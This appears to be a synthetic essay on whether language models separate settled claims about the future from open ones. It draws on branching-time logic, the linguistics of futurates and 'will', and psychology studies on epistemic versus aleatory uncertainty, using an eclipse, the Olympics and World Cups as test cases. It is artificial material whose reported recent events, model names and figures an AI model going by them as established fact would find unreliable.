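# Do language models separate settled claims about the future from contingent ones?

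## What counts as settled, open or merely unknown

People routinely ask language models about things that have not happened yet. Some of these are practically fixed, like the date of the next eclipse, while others could still go either way, like the result of an election. English has many ways to mark the difference ("will", "is due to", "may", "has a 60% chance of"), and readers who can't check the answer depend on them. Language models might use these expressions to separate fixed events from open ones, or they might write about both in the same tone. Finding out which requires a careful definition of "fixed".

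Take five claims as they stand in December 2026.

1. *A total solar eclipse will take place on 2 August 2027.* NASA's *Eclipses During 2027* puts the moment of greatest eclipse at 10:07 Universal Time, with 6 minutes 23 seconds of totality on a track 258 km wide.
2. *The Los Angeles Olympics will open on 14 July 2028.* LA28 (2025), the organising committee, announced the date in a release which also warns that the competition schedule is "subject to change".
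3. *Spain will win the 2030 World Cup.* FIFA (2024) has named the hosts, and Sky Sports gives 21 July 2030 as the date of the final. The winner is anybody's guess.
4. *The next toss of this fair coin will come up heads.*
5. *Spain won the 2026 World Cup.* They did, beating Argentina in a bad-tempered final in July, as ¡Hola! reported. But the match came after the knowledge cutoff of several current models, meaning the date after which their training data contain little or nothing.

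### One past, many continuations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) describes philosophers' standard picture for this, in which time is a tree. Each point on the tree is a moment, and each complete path through it is a history, a full course that events could take. Paths split only going forward, so every moment has exactly one past and may have many futures. Saul Kripke sketched the idea in a letter to the logician Arthur Prior in 1958, and Prior developed it over the following decade.

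In this picture, a claim made at a moment *m* is settled at *m* if it is true on every history that runs through *m* or false on every one. It is open, or contingent, if it is true on some of those histories and false on others.

A claim's status therefore depends on when someone makes it. Prior complained that when philosophers are told something was possible, they too rarely ask "When was it possible?" The winner of the 2026 World Cup was still open in June of that year and permanently settled by the end of July.

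The definitions also do not depend on whether a statement about an open event is already true or false. Aristotle asked this about "There will be a sea battle tomorrow", and thought that if the sentence were already true or false, the battle (or the peace) would be inevitable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* describes later answers. Some philosophers deny that such a sentence has a truth value yet, while others hold that there is one actual future, which makes the sentence true or false now, though nobody can tell which. Openness here means that the battle can happen and can fail to happen, which is compatible with either answer. The meaning of "will" is a separate grammatical question.

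### How settled is settled?

By definition, a claim is either settled or not, but in practice settledness comes in degrees because speakers rarely consider every possible history. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "The sun will rise tomorrow" with "Exactly 3,245 pigeons will walk in Piazza San Marco". Nobody is absolutely certain of the sunrise either, but the ways it could fail are so remote that speakers ignore them.

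When people talk about plans, they leave out some futures that are still possible. *A Dynamic Solution to the Puzzle of Sea Battle* (Ju and Grilletti, 2018) separates two readings of "necessary". Suppose an admiral has decided to order a battle but could still choose not to. The battle is not necessary in the absolute sense, because he is able to do otherwise, but it is necessary in the relative sense, because it will happen whatever he does unless he changes his mind. In the paper's logic, a decision removes the branches of the tree of possible futures on which it is not carried out.

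The eclipse passes the absolute test because no one can change the Moon's motion. The Olympic date passes only the relative test. It is *settled by plan*, meaning that a decision now in force fixes it, but someone could still cancel that decision. This category does not quite fit Ju and Grilletti's logic, because the branches in their tree are an agent's choices, and events that nobody chose can also disrupt a schedule. A pandemic, for example, delayed the opening of the 2020 Tokyo Games until July 2021. Strictly speaking, a claim settled by plan is therefore an open claim that is very likely to come true, and an honest wording mentions the plan.

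Small changes of wording can move a claim from one status to another. It is settled that the Moon will cover the Sun over Luxor on 2 August 2027. Whether a visitor there will see it depends on cloud, which becomes more likely along the track south-east of the city, towards Saudi Arabia and Yemen, according to Space.com's guide, *Total solar eclipse 2027*. The date of the 2030 final is settled by plan, but its winner is open. A model would therefore have to respond to the exact claim in each sentence, because a rule that eclipses are certain and football is not would misclassify some of them.

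### The objection from determinism

If the laws of physics and the present state of the universe fix everything that follows, only one future is possible. Every claim about the future is then settled, and calling one "open" means only that we don't know whether it is true. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, call a similar view orthodox: in a deterministic world, any probability short of certainty reflects only an observer's missing information. They attribute this view to Karl Popper, David Lewis and, more recently, Jonathan Schaffer.

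Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started*, point out that a tossed coin obeys Newtonian mechanics but looks random because tiny differences in position and force decide the outcome. In their experiment, 48 people tossed coins 350,757 times. Heads came up 50.0% of the time, but the coin landed on the face it had started on 50.8% of the time. Knowing the starting face therefore improves a prediction by less than one percentage point, although on the standard physical model, knowing everything about the toss would be enough to predict the result.

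List and Pivato reply that openness depends on the level at which one describes the world. They illustrate this with a toy system whose state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step a number up to ½ doubles, and a number *s* above ½ becomes 2 − 2*s*. Each number therefore fixes the next, so 1/7 is always followed by 2/7, 4/7, 6/7, 2/7 and so on. A coarser description of the same system records only A when the number is at most ½ and B when it is higher. The run from 1/7 becomes A, A, B, B, A. After a first A the next letter may be A or B, depending on whether the hidden number lies below or above ¼. More generally, the starting numbers that fit a given record of *t* letters fill an interval of width 1/2<sup>*t*</sup>, half of which leads to A next and half to B. At the level of letters, then, two continuations are possible at every step, each with a natural chance of ½, even though the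 underlying numbers are deterministic.

One objection is that anyone who knew the number could predict the letter. List and Pivato reply that this mixes two levels of description, and that claims about letters must be judged by what the history of letters leaves possible. I doubt that persuades someone who thinks only the bottom level is real.

The distinction still holds for that person, in a weaker form. Astronomers already have everything they need to predict the eclipse, but no facts that anyone could collect in December 2026 would be enough to identify the 2030 champions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from predictability, because chaos can make even a small, well-defined system impossible for any finite forecaster to predict.

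### Two kinds of uncertainty

This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between *epistemic* and *aleatory* uncertainty. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) starts with Barack Obama's decision to raid a compound in Pakistan in 2011. Obama put the odds that Osama bin Laden was inside at 55 to 45. That uncertainty was epistemic because it came from missing knowledge, and more information would have removed it. Uncertainty about whether the raid would go to plan was largely aleatory, meaning that it came from chance in the world and would remain even with all the available information.

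In List and Pivato's test, uncertainty is purely epistemic if complete information about everything up to now would move the probability to 0 or 1. Someone halfway through a recording of an old football match may give their team a two-thirds chance of winning, but full knowledge of football history would settle the result. That knowledge would not settle tomorrow's match. The World Cups of 2026 and 2030 are almost exactly such a pair.

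Settled and open describe a claim at a given time, while epistemic and aleatory describe a person's uncertainty about it. A person can have both kinds of uncertainty about the same claim. For example, uncertainty about the 2030 winner comes partly from not knowing the squads and partly from luck, so research can reduce it but not eliminate it.

A claim's probability does not show whether the claim is settled or open. If someone draws a ball from an urn of 50 red and 50 black balls without looking at it, the chance that it is red is 50% both before and after the draw, although the draw settles the claim. An open claim can also be almost certain. The claim that a fair coin will not land heads on all of its next twenty tosses is open, but the odds in its favor are better than a million to one.

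People react to whether an outcome is still undecided or already decided but unknown to them, even when the odds are the same. Fox and Ülkümen describe an experiment in which children aged four to six placed trays under coloured doors to catch a block from a bag. Before the experimenter had drawn the block, most children put a tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn it without showing it, most guessed and put a tray under just one door.

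### What a language model adds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens based on the prompt and the text so far, and the program picks one and adds it to the text. After "The winner of the 2030 World Cup will be", a model may spread its probability over Spain, France and Brazil, but the finished sentence will contain only one name.

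Those probabilities are also not the odds that the sentence is true. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence over Time* that the combined probability of a whole answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, whether or not it is correct. Readers usually see only the answer's wording, not these figures. The wording can include *hedges*, such as "probably" or "it seems", which weaken commitment to a claim, and *verbalised confidence*, the confidence a model states in words or as a number. Stated probabilities are *calibrated* when they match how often the events happen, so that about seven in ten claims given a 70% chance come true.

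Language models have a knowledge cutoff, a complication that human forecasters mostly avoid. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page gives June 2026 for a model released on 1 September. The result of the July final is therefore *settled but unknown* to both models, because it is already fixed but missing from their training data. Whether this label applies depends on the model as well as the claim. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, so the 2024 American presidential election falls after the first cutoff and before the second. Web search can supply the result of the 2026 final but not that of the 2030 final, which has not been played.

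### Three hypotheses

Models might overstate certainty, hedge everything alike, or track the difference. For the five claims, each hypothesis predicts roughly the following.

| Claim | Overstates certainty | Hedges everything alike | Tracks the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse, 2027 | "will take place" | "is likely to take place" | "will take place" |
| Olympic opening, 2028 | "will open on 14 July", with no mention of a plan | "is likely to open on 14 July" | "is scheduled to open on 14 July" |
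| World Cup winner, 2030 | Names a winner, or gives a favourite far too high a chance | "is likely to be Spain" | Spreads chances over several teams and calls the result open |
| Coin toss | Picks a side | "is likely to be heads" | 50% |
| World Cup winner, 2026 | Asserts a winner without evidence | "is likely to be Spain" | Places the match in the past and the result beyond the training data |

The evidence comes from comparing rows, because a single answer can fit more than one hypothesis. An overconfident model and one that separates settled claims from contingent ones would both write a flat "will" for the eclipse, and a cautious answer about 2030 fits a model that is cautious about everything. The coin is probably the weakest test, because "50%" is a textbook phrase that a model can repeat without distinguishing anything. The 2026 final may be the hardest, because much of the training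 text about it predates the match. A model could handle the other four claims well and still describe the finished game as upcoming. A real model's wording may also fit one hypothesis while its numbers fit another.

People making plans should treat these cases differently. Fox and Ülkümen observe that people can reduce epistemic uncertainty by looking for information but can only manage aleatory uncertainty. A traveller can book a room in Luxor today for the eclipse on 2 August 2027 and worry only about cloud. A traveller to Los Angeles should buy a refundable ticket and check the schedule again. A supporter who wants to see Spain in the 2030 final can't look up whether Spain will be in it, so they need a booking they can cancel if Spain are eliminated. An answer that states the 2030 winner as fact hides that need, and a vague "it's hard to say" about the 2026 final can stop a reader from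 looking up the result.

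## How English marks a settled or an open future

English speakers can leave out "will" when they mention some future events but not others. "The Yankees play the Red Sox tomorrow" sounds normal, but "The Yankees play well tomorrow" sounds wrong without "will". Similarly, people say "I get my paycheck tomorrow" but not "I get a cold tomorrow". The linguist George Lakoff published these examples in 1971 and credited K. Burt with the observation. Linguists call a sentence about the future with no future marker a *futurate*. Futurates correspond only loosely to settled claims, although the Yankees examples fit the pattern, since the game is already on the calendar and the quality of the play is still open.

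### Sureness, plans and schedules

Lakoff proposed that speakers can drop "will" when they take for granted that they can be sure of the event. Another linguist, Vetter, pointed to "I'm not sure that the Yankees play the Red Sox tomorrow", which is a good sentence even though, on Lakoff's account, the speaker would be denying what they take for granted. Vetter concluded that the event has to be planned.

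In *On the Semantics of Futurate Sentences* (1973), Goodman rejected both planning and certainty as explanations of when the present tense can describe a future event. Nobody plans the sunset or an eclipse, yet "The sun sets at 8:39 tomorrow" and "An eclipse occurs tomorrow morning" are acceptable, while "It rains tomorrow" is not. Someone might say that God plans the sunset, but God would then plan the rain too, so a plan still wouldn't explain the difference. Certainty doesn't explain it either, because "It's too bad that the Yankees play well tomorrow" is unacceptable even though "it's too bad" treats the good play as a fact.

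Goodman's own condition is that the speaker believes something already in place will result in the event. A fixture list and the positions of the Sun and Moon are already in place, but speakers do not think of the weather as settled in this way. Goodman suggests that "It rains tomorrow" would be fine on a lunar base where a weatherman controls the rain with levers.

The best evidence for this condition comes from the reasons people can give for not knowing. Someone can say "I don't know whether the Yankees play tomorrow, because it's Memorial Day", since a holiday may have affected the schedule. "Because it may rain" sounds wrong as a reason, since rain affects the game but not the schedule. If "play" is replaced with "will play", both reasons work. "The Yankees are defeating the Red Sox tomorrow" is also bad on its own, but Goodman accepts it after "It is prearranged that", because someone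 has then planned the result, as in match-fixing.

According to *Why Plain Futurates Are Different*, by Rullmann, Huijsmans and colleagues, Bridget Copley's account of futurates also started from a plan, with a "director", and later turned to direct causes, which can be either intentions or physical tendencies. The later version covers sunsets, which nobody plans, and comes close to Goodman's account.

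Rullmann and colleagues (2021) think these accounts miss a difference between *progressive* futurates ("is playing") and *plain* futurates ("plays"). They asked 34 native speakers to rate sentences in context from 1 (fully acceptable) to 4. The table gives some of the average ratings, with each event's status added in the terms defined earlier.

| Sentence | Situation | Status of the event | Rating |
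|---|---|---|---|
| "Our street is holding a block party on March 25th" | A one-off party | Settled by plan | 1.12 |
| "Our street holds a block party on March 25th" | A one-off party | Settled by plan | 2.85 |
| "Our street holds its block party on March 25th" | Every street has a date on a list | Settled by plan | 1.21 |
| "The sun rises tomorrow morning at 6:30" | Planning a day out | Settled | 1.15 |
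| "The sun rises tomorrow" | Comforting a frightened child | Settled | 2.65 |
| "It rains tomorrow" | Advice on what to pack | Open | 2.70 |
| "It rains tomorrow starting at 3pm" | Reading out a forecast | Open | 1.74 |

Their explanation is that a plain futurate needs a schedule, which they define as a set of answers to a question with several slots, such as "Who does which chore on which day?" One party on one date is not a schedule, and neither is the fact that the sun comes up. The speaker must also be able to read the claim off the schedule. With a calendar open, "I am quite busy tomorrow" gets 1.06, but "I am tired tomorrow" gets 3.54, because tiredness results from the appointments and is not itself on the calendar.

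The ratings therefore do not track how settled an event is. The plain futurate still fails for the sunrise, which is as settled as anything in daily life, when no timetable is in view, yet it improves considerably for rain, which is open, when there is a forecast to read from. Progressive futurates are an even poorer guide to settledness, because a single intention is enough to make them acceptable. "The tide is coming in at noon today" scored 1.26, about the same as the plain version, although some linguists had ruled out progressive futurates for natural events. A writer who says "The final takes place on 21 July 2030" shows that a calendar exists, but not how likely it is to change.

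### Was the Tokyo sentence false?

Suppose a travel writer wrote in January 2020, "The Olympics open in Tokyo in July." The organisers postponed the Games in March. The sentence was either a false claim about what would happen in July or a true claim about a plan that later changed.

Rullmann and colleagues' account supports the second answer. They argue that a plain futurate describes the schedule in force when someone speaks, and the schedule in January had the Games opening in July. As evidence, they report that after a change to the fixture list, speakers accept "In the original schedule, the Red Sox played the Yankees tomorrow", with a rating of 1.55. The game would have been tomorrow, so the past tense can only refer to the time of the schedule. When the sentence didn't mention the schedule, speakers found the past tense with "tomorrow" less acceptable, rating it 3.30. Similarly, someone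 in April 2020 could have said that in the original schedule the Games opened that July.

Hearers still presume, though, that the schedule is correct and that the events on it will happen. Rullmann and colleagues found that speakers mind only a little when someone states a plain futurate and then casts doubt on the event, which Copley and others had held a speaker cannot do. "The Red Sox play the Yankees tomorrow, but it probably won't happen" scored 1.48 with a storm on the way, and adding "According to the schedule" improved the score to 1.09. A writer who stated "The Olympics open in July" in early March 2020 while privately expecting a postponement would have described the schedule correctly but misled readers about the event.

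Other theories treat the January sentence differently. Stefan Kaufmann's theory puts a silent necessity operator in plain futurates and allows them only for claims whose truth is settled. The July opening was never strictly settled. *The semantics of the future* (Copley 2002) analyses futurates as claims about every future in some set of possible futures. On that analysis, the January sentence can be true only if the set leaves out the futures in which the plan collapses. The schedule account needs no such exclusion and also explains the past-tense examples, so it looks like the best of the three here, although its evidence comes from baseball sentences and a few dozen speakers.

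A plan is not enough to make a sentence with "will" true. In *Selection Function Semantics for Will*, the philosophers Cariani and Santorio discuss "The 2022 World Cup will take place in Qatar", which they wrote years before the tournament. They say the sentence would have been false if a chain of flukes had moved the tournament to Iceland, however firm the plan was at the time. Similarly, "The Olympics will open in Tokyo in July 2020" is false because the Games did not open then. "The Olympics are due to open in July" can be true even if the Games are later postponed, because it describes the plan.

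### How strong the evidence is, and where it comes from

English also has words that show how strongly a speaker's evidence supports a claim (*epistemic modality*). From strongest to weakest, they are usually ranked "must", "will", "probably", "may", "might". "Must" means that the evidence leaves no alternative, "probably" means that the claim is more likely than not, and "may" and "might" mean that the evidence does not rule it out. Many speakers hear "might" as slightly weaker than "may". "Must" is awkward for future events because "The Games must open in July" sounds like an order, so people tend to say "are bound to" or "are certain to" instead.

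This order reflects how much evidence a speaker needs before using each word. Ranking the resulting sentences by probability gives a different order. *Quantifiers for a Modal Future* (Willer, 2025) shows this with a fair six-sided die. Before the throw, "The die might come up 1" is certainly true, "The die must come up 1" is certainly false, and "The die will come up 1" has a probability of one in six. "Must" and "might" describe the state of the evidence, which the speaker already knows, while "will" describes what the die does. A forecaster can therefore accurately write that an event "might" happen whether its chance is 17% or 70%, so the word tells readers little about how likely the event is.

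Modal words can mark the source of a claim as well as its strength. Cariani observes in *The Modal Future* that "The laundry must be done by now" is a confident remark but sounds odd from someone looking at the clean clothes. "The laundry will be done by now" sounds odd there too. Both sentences suggest that the speaker has worked this out without looking. But the two words are not interchangeable, since people explain a late arrival with "he must have overslept" and never with "he will have overslept". "Must" can also sound weaker than a plain "is", because it shows that the speaker has not checked.

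Nobody can observe the future, so a speaker who uses "will" about a future event is inferring it, not reporting something they have seen. The useful distinction is between kinds of inference. Orbital mechanics supports the claim about the 2027 eclipse, an official announcement supports the Olympic date, and a football fan's pick for 2030 rests on form and hope. English verbs have no endings that mark these grounds, so speakers who want to show them have to add a phrase such as "according to the schedule" or "on current form".

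### Is "will" a tense?

Schoolbooks treat "will" as the future tense, the counterpart of "-ed" for the past, and many philosophers agree. On this view, "will" only moves the time forward, so "It will rain" is true if it rains later in the actual course of events.

Most linguists instead classify "will" with "must" and "might" as a *modal*, a word that has the hearer consider other possible courses of events. One reason is that "will" can describe the present, as it does with "by now". Another is that "will" can depend on a supposition from an earlier sentence, as in Cariani and Santorio's example: "The supplies might arrive tomorrow. It will be late in the day." Hearers understand the second sentence to mean that the supplies will be late *if* they arrive. The past tense does not work this way, so "The supplies might have arrived yesterday. It was late in the day" is not coherent.

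If "will" is a modal, the obvious theory is that it works like "must" and makes a claim about all the relevant possibilities. "It will rain" then means that it rains in every history still open. Some versions count only the most likely histories, the most normal ones, or those that best match what the speaker knows.

Cariani and Santorio argue that any theory of "will" has to account for the modal behaviour just described, the way "will" combines with "not", and the fact that people can reasonably be unsure about the future. The theory that "will" covers all possibilities has trouble with "not". "It will not rain" and "It is not the case that it will rain" mean the same. If "will" meant "on every open history", the first sentence would mean that it stays dry on every open history, and the second only that it stays dry on some. "Must" does behave like that, since denying that Sam must pass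 an exam to graduate does not mean that Sam must fail it.

Reasonable uncertainty is the harder problem. In their example, a colleague called Cynthia tosses a fair coin each day to decide whether to wear a Warriors cap or a Giants cap, so the sensible credence (degree of belief) in "Cynthia will wear a Warriors cap" is 0.5. But suppose the sentence means that she wears the Warriors cap on every open history.

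1. The toss is open, so some histories have the Warriors cap and some the Giants cap.
2. Anyone who knows about the coin knows this.
3. They therefore know that she does not wear the Warriors cap on every history.
4. So they should be certain that the sentence is false and give it a credence of zero.

The same reasoning gives zero belief to "Cynthia will wear the Giants cap", even though "Cynthia will wear one cap or the other" gets full belief. Narrowing the set to the most likely or most normal histories does not help, because the coin makes both caps equally likely and equally normal. Copley's version adds a presupposition that all the histories agree, which fixes the problem with "not". In Cynthia's case the presupposition fails, so the sentence is like "The King of France is bald". Nobody would bet on that at any odds, but people would happily take an even-money bet on the Warriors cap.

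Cariani and Santorio solve this by having "will" pick out one history instead of covering them all. They borrow the *selection function*, which Robert Stalnaker invented for "if" sentences. It takes a history *h* and a set of histories and returns a single history. The function obeys two rules.

- *Inclusion:* the history it returns belongs to the set.
- *Centering:* if *h* itself belongs to the set, the function returns *h*.

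For a simple sentence, the set *H* contains every history that matches *h* up to now. "Will A" is true on *h* if A is true on *s*(*h*, *H*), the selected history. Since *h* matches itself up to now, it belongs to *H*, and Centering makes *s*(*h*, *H*) = *h*. So "Cynthia will wear a Warriors cap" is true on exactly the histories where she wears one. Those histories have half the total probability, so the credence is 0.5. *Will done Better* (Cariani and Santorio 2018) has a longer version of the argument with a third option, no cap, which makes the credence one third by the same steps.

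This view also gives the right result for "not", because A is either true or false on a single history. In plain sentences, the truth conditions are the same as on the tense view. The function matters when an "if" removes histories from the set, because the actual history may be among them, and the function then has to select another one.

Willer thinks linguists can keep one theory for all modals. In his account, "will" still means "in every case", but it ranges over a set containing only one history, and there is one such set for each possible candidate for the actual course of events. Someone who thinks the die is fair neither accepts nor rejects "The die will come up 1", since it is true for some candidates and false for others. Its probability is the chance that complete information would lead them to accept it, which is one sixth. "Must" and "might" still depend on the speaker's actual,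 incomplete information, so "The die must come up 1" has probability zero and "The die might come up 1" has probability one. A review of Cariani's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews had already suggested that a universal reading could match the selection theory if it ranked the histories without ties and put the actual one first.

Bonomi and Del Prete, whom Cariani discusses, propose that "will" has two meanings, one for settled claims and one for open ones. On their view, "The next Olympics will be in Beijing", said in January 2008, meant that the Games were in Beijing on every possibility the evidence allowed, whereas "The die will come up six" is only about the course of events that actually happens. Cariani replies that "will" has the same meaning in both sentences and only the evidence differs. *Will done Better* argues more sharply against this kind of ambiguity. If "will" could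 also mean "on every open history", then "The probability that Cynthia will wear a Warriors cap is 0" should have a reading on which it is true, but nobody hears such a reading.

Cariani and Santorio disagree with Willer about how to build the theory, but both sides give the cap sentence a middling credence. Neither side makes settledness part of the meaning of "will", so the word means the same in "The Moon will cover the Sun over Luxor" as in "Spain will win in 2030".

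### Whether open claims are true yet

Aristotle's question about the sea battle is also a question about what the word "will" means. MacFarlane sets out the main positions in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*. One, discussed earlier, is that there is a single actual future. Cariani and Santorio's theory also uses a single actual future but allows that it may be indeterminate which one it is. Richmond Thomason argued in 1970 that a claim is true now only if it holds on every open history and false only if it fails on every one, so open claims, which hold on some and fail on others, are neither. MacFarlane accepts this and adds that whether a claim is true depends on when somebody assesses it. Patrick Todd argues that open claims are all false.

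| Position | "Spain will win the 2030 World Cup", judged in 2026 | The same remark, looking back after a Spanish win |
|---|---|---|
| One actual future | Already true or false | It was true |
| Cariani and Santorio, if the future is open | True or false, but indeterminate which | It was true |
| Thomason | Neither | People can correctly call it true |
| MacFarlane | Neither | True, as assessed from then |
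| Todd | False | It was false all the same |

Todd's position is attractive because it keeps classical logic and needs no facts about the future beyond what the past and present supply. A serious drawback is that if "Spain will win" and "Spain will not win" are both false, it is hard to see why anyone should bet on either or give either a 30% chance. Todd answers that "It will probably rain" should be read as describing the world's present tendency to produce rain, not as giving a probability to "It will rain". MacFarlane objects that people easily understand "It's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow", where "likely" covers a past event and a future one together. He adds that someone who believes a coin's fall is already determined can still give heads a 50% chance without believing in any objective tendency.

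Checking forecasts against results treats "Spain will win" as a claim that the final can prove right. As the last column of the table shows, every position except Todd's supports this practice. MacFarlane has doubts about Cariani and Santorio's position too, because he does not see what "indeterminate" could mean here beyond the fact that several futures are possible.

### When a speaker may say it flatly

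People make open claims such as "I'll be on the 9:30 train" every day. But if such claims are not true yet and, on a common view, people should assert only what is true, then nobody should ever make them. Cariani reports that MacFarlane is prepared to accept this consequence: a traveller reminded of possible strikes must take the remark back, vouch that there will be no strike, or explain that they meant something weaker, such as "barring strikes".

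Cariani finds this hard to believe. If someone is about to drop a crystal statuette from a tenth-floor balcony, "It will break" is safer to assert than many claims about the past. The weaker meaning does not fit ordinary conversation either. When a child says "I will have dinner tonight" and a parent answers "I hope so", the parent is hoping for dinner, and it would be strange to hope for a high probability of dinner.

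Cariani proposes that when someone makes an assertion about an open future, it is unsettled whether they have kept to the rule of truth until the event happens or fails to happen. The Notre Dame review questions how this could guide anyone, since a responsible speaker wants a reason to think they are keeping the rule when they speak. The proposal also treats a coin toss and an Olympic opening alike, because both are strictly open. A theory has to include the speaker's evidence to explain why "The coin will land tails" is a bad thing to say and "The Games will open in July 2028" is not.

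Many philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know, but predicting has a lower standard. Matthew Benton and John Turri proposed in 2014 that a person may predict something if they properly expect it, meaning that they think it more likely than not and their evidence supports them. Cariani considers this too strict. He says he can reasonably predict that Spain will win the World Cup even if he would not bet on Spain against all the other teams combined. In his view, the evidence only has to make Spain more likely to win than each relevant alternative. He also requires that the evidence shared in the conversation not already settle the matter, and that there be a serious possibility that evidence settling it will turn up.

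An assertion sounds self-defeating if the speaker adds that they don't know it to be true. This is true of "She won but I don't know that she did" and also of "She will win but I don't know that she will." But "I predict that she will win but I don't know that she will" is reasonable. Cariani concludes that a bare "will" sentence is normally a full assertion, even when it is also a prediction, and has to meet the higher standard for assertions.

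High probability alone does not justify a flat "will" or "won't". Before a fair lottery is drawn, a ticket holder who has only the odds to go on can say "I predict that my ticket will not win", but should not flatly say "My ticket will not win". The same should hold for twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, where the careful wording is "almost certainly won't". Matthew Weiner disagrees and thinks that speakers can make flat predictions while admitting that they do not know. Cariani answers that Weiner's example contains the words "my prediction is", which already lower the standard. If Weiner is right, a pundit's "Spain will win it" is more acceptable than it seems.

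Predictions can also be about the past. Cariani's example is a friend who sat a test in the morning and went on holiday without telling anyone the result. "I predict that she passed" is acceptable even though a computer has already graded the test. A language model whose training data stop before July 2026 is in a similar position with that year's World Cup final. It could properly write "I predict that Spain won" if its evidence favoured Spain and the user had not yet seen the score.

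A speaker has no basis for saying even "I predict heads" about a fair coin toss, because heads and tails are equally likely. A speaker can say flatly that the Olympics "will" open on a given date if people can know that a well-supported plan will go ahead. Ordinary speakers talk as if they can know this, but the postponement of the Tokyo Games from 2020 to 2021 raises doubts about how often they are right.

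### What a bare "will" gives away

An unqualified "will" commits the speaker to some confidence in the event, so "I will arrive on the 9:30 train but there might be a strike" sounds close to a contradiction. Someone who follows the usual norms and says that an event will happen isn't treating it as an even chance. But they may be relying on physics, a published plan or a strong hunch, and they would use "will" in each case. A speaker who ignores the norms may have no grounds at all.

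To say that an outcome is open, an English speaker can use words such as "Spain might win and might not" or "Nobody knows who will win". Putting "not" in front of "will" doesn't work, because "It is not the case that Spain will win" means that Spain will fail to win, which is another claim about an open event.

How a speaker's wording changes from one event to another is better evidence of their view. If the speaker uses a bare "will" for the eclipse, the Games and the 2030 winner, a reader can still ask whether each event could fail to happen. A speaker who distinguishes settled events from open ones will say no for the eclipse, but will mention that the organisers could change the date of the Games. Experiments are needed to show how closely people and models follow these norms.

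## How people word the two kinds of uncertainty

English speakers have two common ways to express uncertainty as a number. Someone who missed a match might say "I'm 80% sure that Spain won" or "I think there's an 80% chance that Spain won". Most research on the language of uncertainty has measured which numbers people attach to words such as "likely", and by that measure the two sentences are equivalent because both express 80%. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016) asked instead whether the choice between them depends on the kind of uncertainty the speaker has in mind.

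They call sentences with "sure", "confident" or "certain" *confidence statements*, and sentences with "chance", "likely" or "probability" *likelihood statements*. They hypothesize that people use confidence statements mainly for epistemic uncertainty and likelihood statements mainly for aleatory uncertainty. "I'm 75% sure the Amazon is longer than the Nile" sounds natural because the rivers have definite lengths that the speaker doesn't know. "There's a 75% chance a fair coin will land heads at least once in two flips" sounds better than "I'm 75% sure it will."

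But the length of the Nile is also settled, while the coin flips are still open, so these two examples can't show whether speakers respond to the kind of uncertainty or to whether the claim is settled.

### A newspaper sample

In the first of the six studies, the researchers searched *New York Times* articles from 2008 and 2009 and kept sentences in which a person expressed a degree of belief about an identifiable event. This gave them 361 confidence statements and 604 likelihood statements. Two coders who did not know the hypothesis then classified each one.

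Speakers used likelihood statements for 71% of future events, 46% of present events and 45% of past events. They used them for 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, and for 51% of those based on intuition or given without a source. They used them in 69% of cases where they had no control over the event, and in 21% of cases where they had some influence.

The 26-point gap between future and past, which might suggest that people's wording depends on whether an event is settled, disappears in a regression that controls for the statements' other coded features. In that regression, moving an event from the future to the past raised the probability of a confidence statement by half a percentage point, which is indistinguishable from zero. Having some influence over the event raised it by 43 points.

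This result doesn't quite rule out an effect of openness. Among other features, the analysis held constant the coders' impression of whether the uncertainty came from the speaker's ignorance or from randomness in the world. If open events strike people as random because they are open, holding that impression constant removes part of the effect. The result does suggest that talking about the future is not enough by itself to produce likelihood wording. A bigger problem with using the sample as a baseline for models is that the search found only sentences with an expression of confidence or likelihood, which excludes flat statements such as "The Moon will cover the Sun."

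### Which sentence sounds more natural

In the next study, 154 students each read ten events from a list of twenty. For each event they chose between "I am __% sure that" and "I think there is a __% chance that", then filled in the number. They also rated how knowable and how random each event was on seven-point scales. Overall, the choices split evenly. Students chose "sure" about three percentage points more often for each extra point of knowability, and about two percentage points less often for each extra point of randomness.

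Those effects are in the predicted direction, but small. Students also preferred "sure" for events they thought probable, giving an average probability of 75% when they chose "sure" and 53% when they chose "chance". They preferred "sure" for their own future behaviour too. In a follow-up with 40 students, those who felt more in control of their lives chose "sure" more often for their own futures, but not reliably more often for events in the wider world.

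The ratings show that an ordinary event rarely involves only one kind of uncertainty. Students put next Tuesday's high temperature in Los Angeles above the middle of both scales, at 5.17 for knowability and 4.86 for randomness. They rated "Intelligent life exists on other planets" as slightly more random (4.18) than knowable (3.88), although the answer is already fixed. That was the only settled claim on the list. The other nineteen were open claims about the future, so the study could not compare the two groups.

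### What the wording suggests

Listeners also draw conclusions from the choice of words. Ülkümen and colleagues showed 128 students pairs of speakers who gave the same number in different words, and asked which speaker had reasoned in a given way. When one speaker was "80% sure" that the Warriors had won last night and the other saw "an 80% chance", 85% of the students thought the first was trying to recall a newspaper report. When the speakers were two doctors diagnosing Crohn's disease, only 62% matched wording to reasoning as the researchers had predicted. The 105 of the 128 students who always gave different reasons to different speakers made an average of 7.8 predicted matches out of ten, compared with 5 expected from guessing.

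The wording also affects which events come to mind. When 374 people completed sentences such as "I am 60% sure that" and "I think there is a 60% chance that", they followed openings about confidence, like the first, with events that they later rated as more epistemic. Judges who could not see the openings agreed. But wording, the stated percentage and the order of the questions together explained less than 5% of the variation in the ratings.

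The last study is the most useful for separating uncertainty from settledness, because its event was settled for everyone. The researchers asked 299 students whether a friend, Tom, had worn a cap the day before. Each student was given a memory of seeing Tom in a lecture, with either a vague sense or a clearer impression that he had a cap on. Each was also told how often Tom wore a cap, either a few times a week or almost every day. Some students completed "I am __% sure" and the rest completed "I'd say there is a __% chance".

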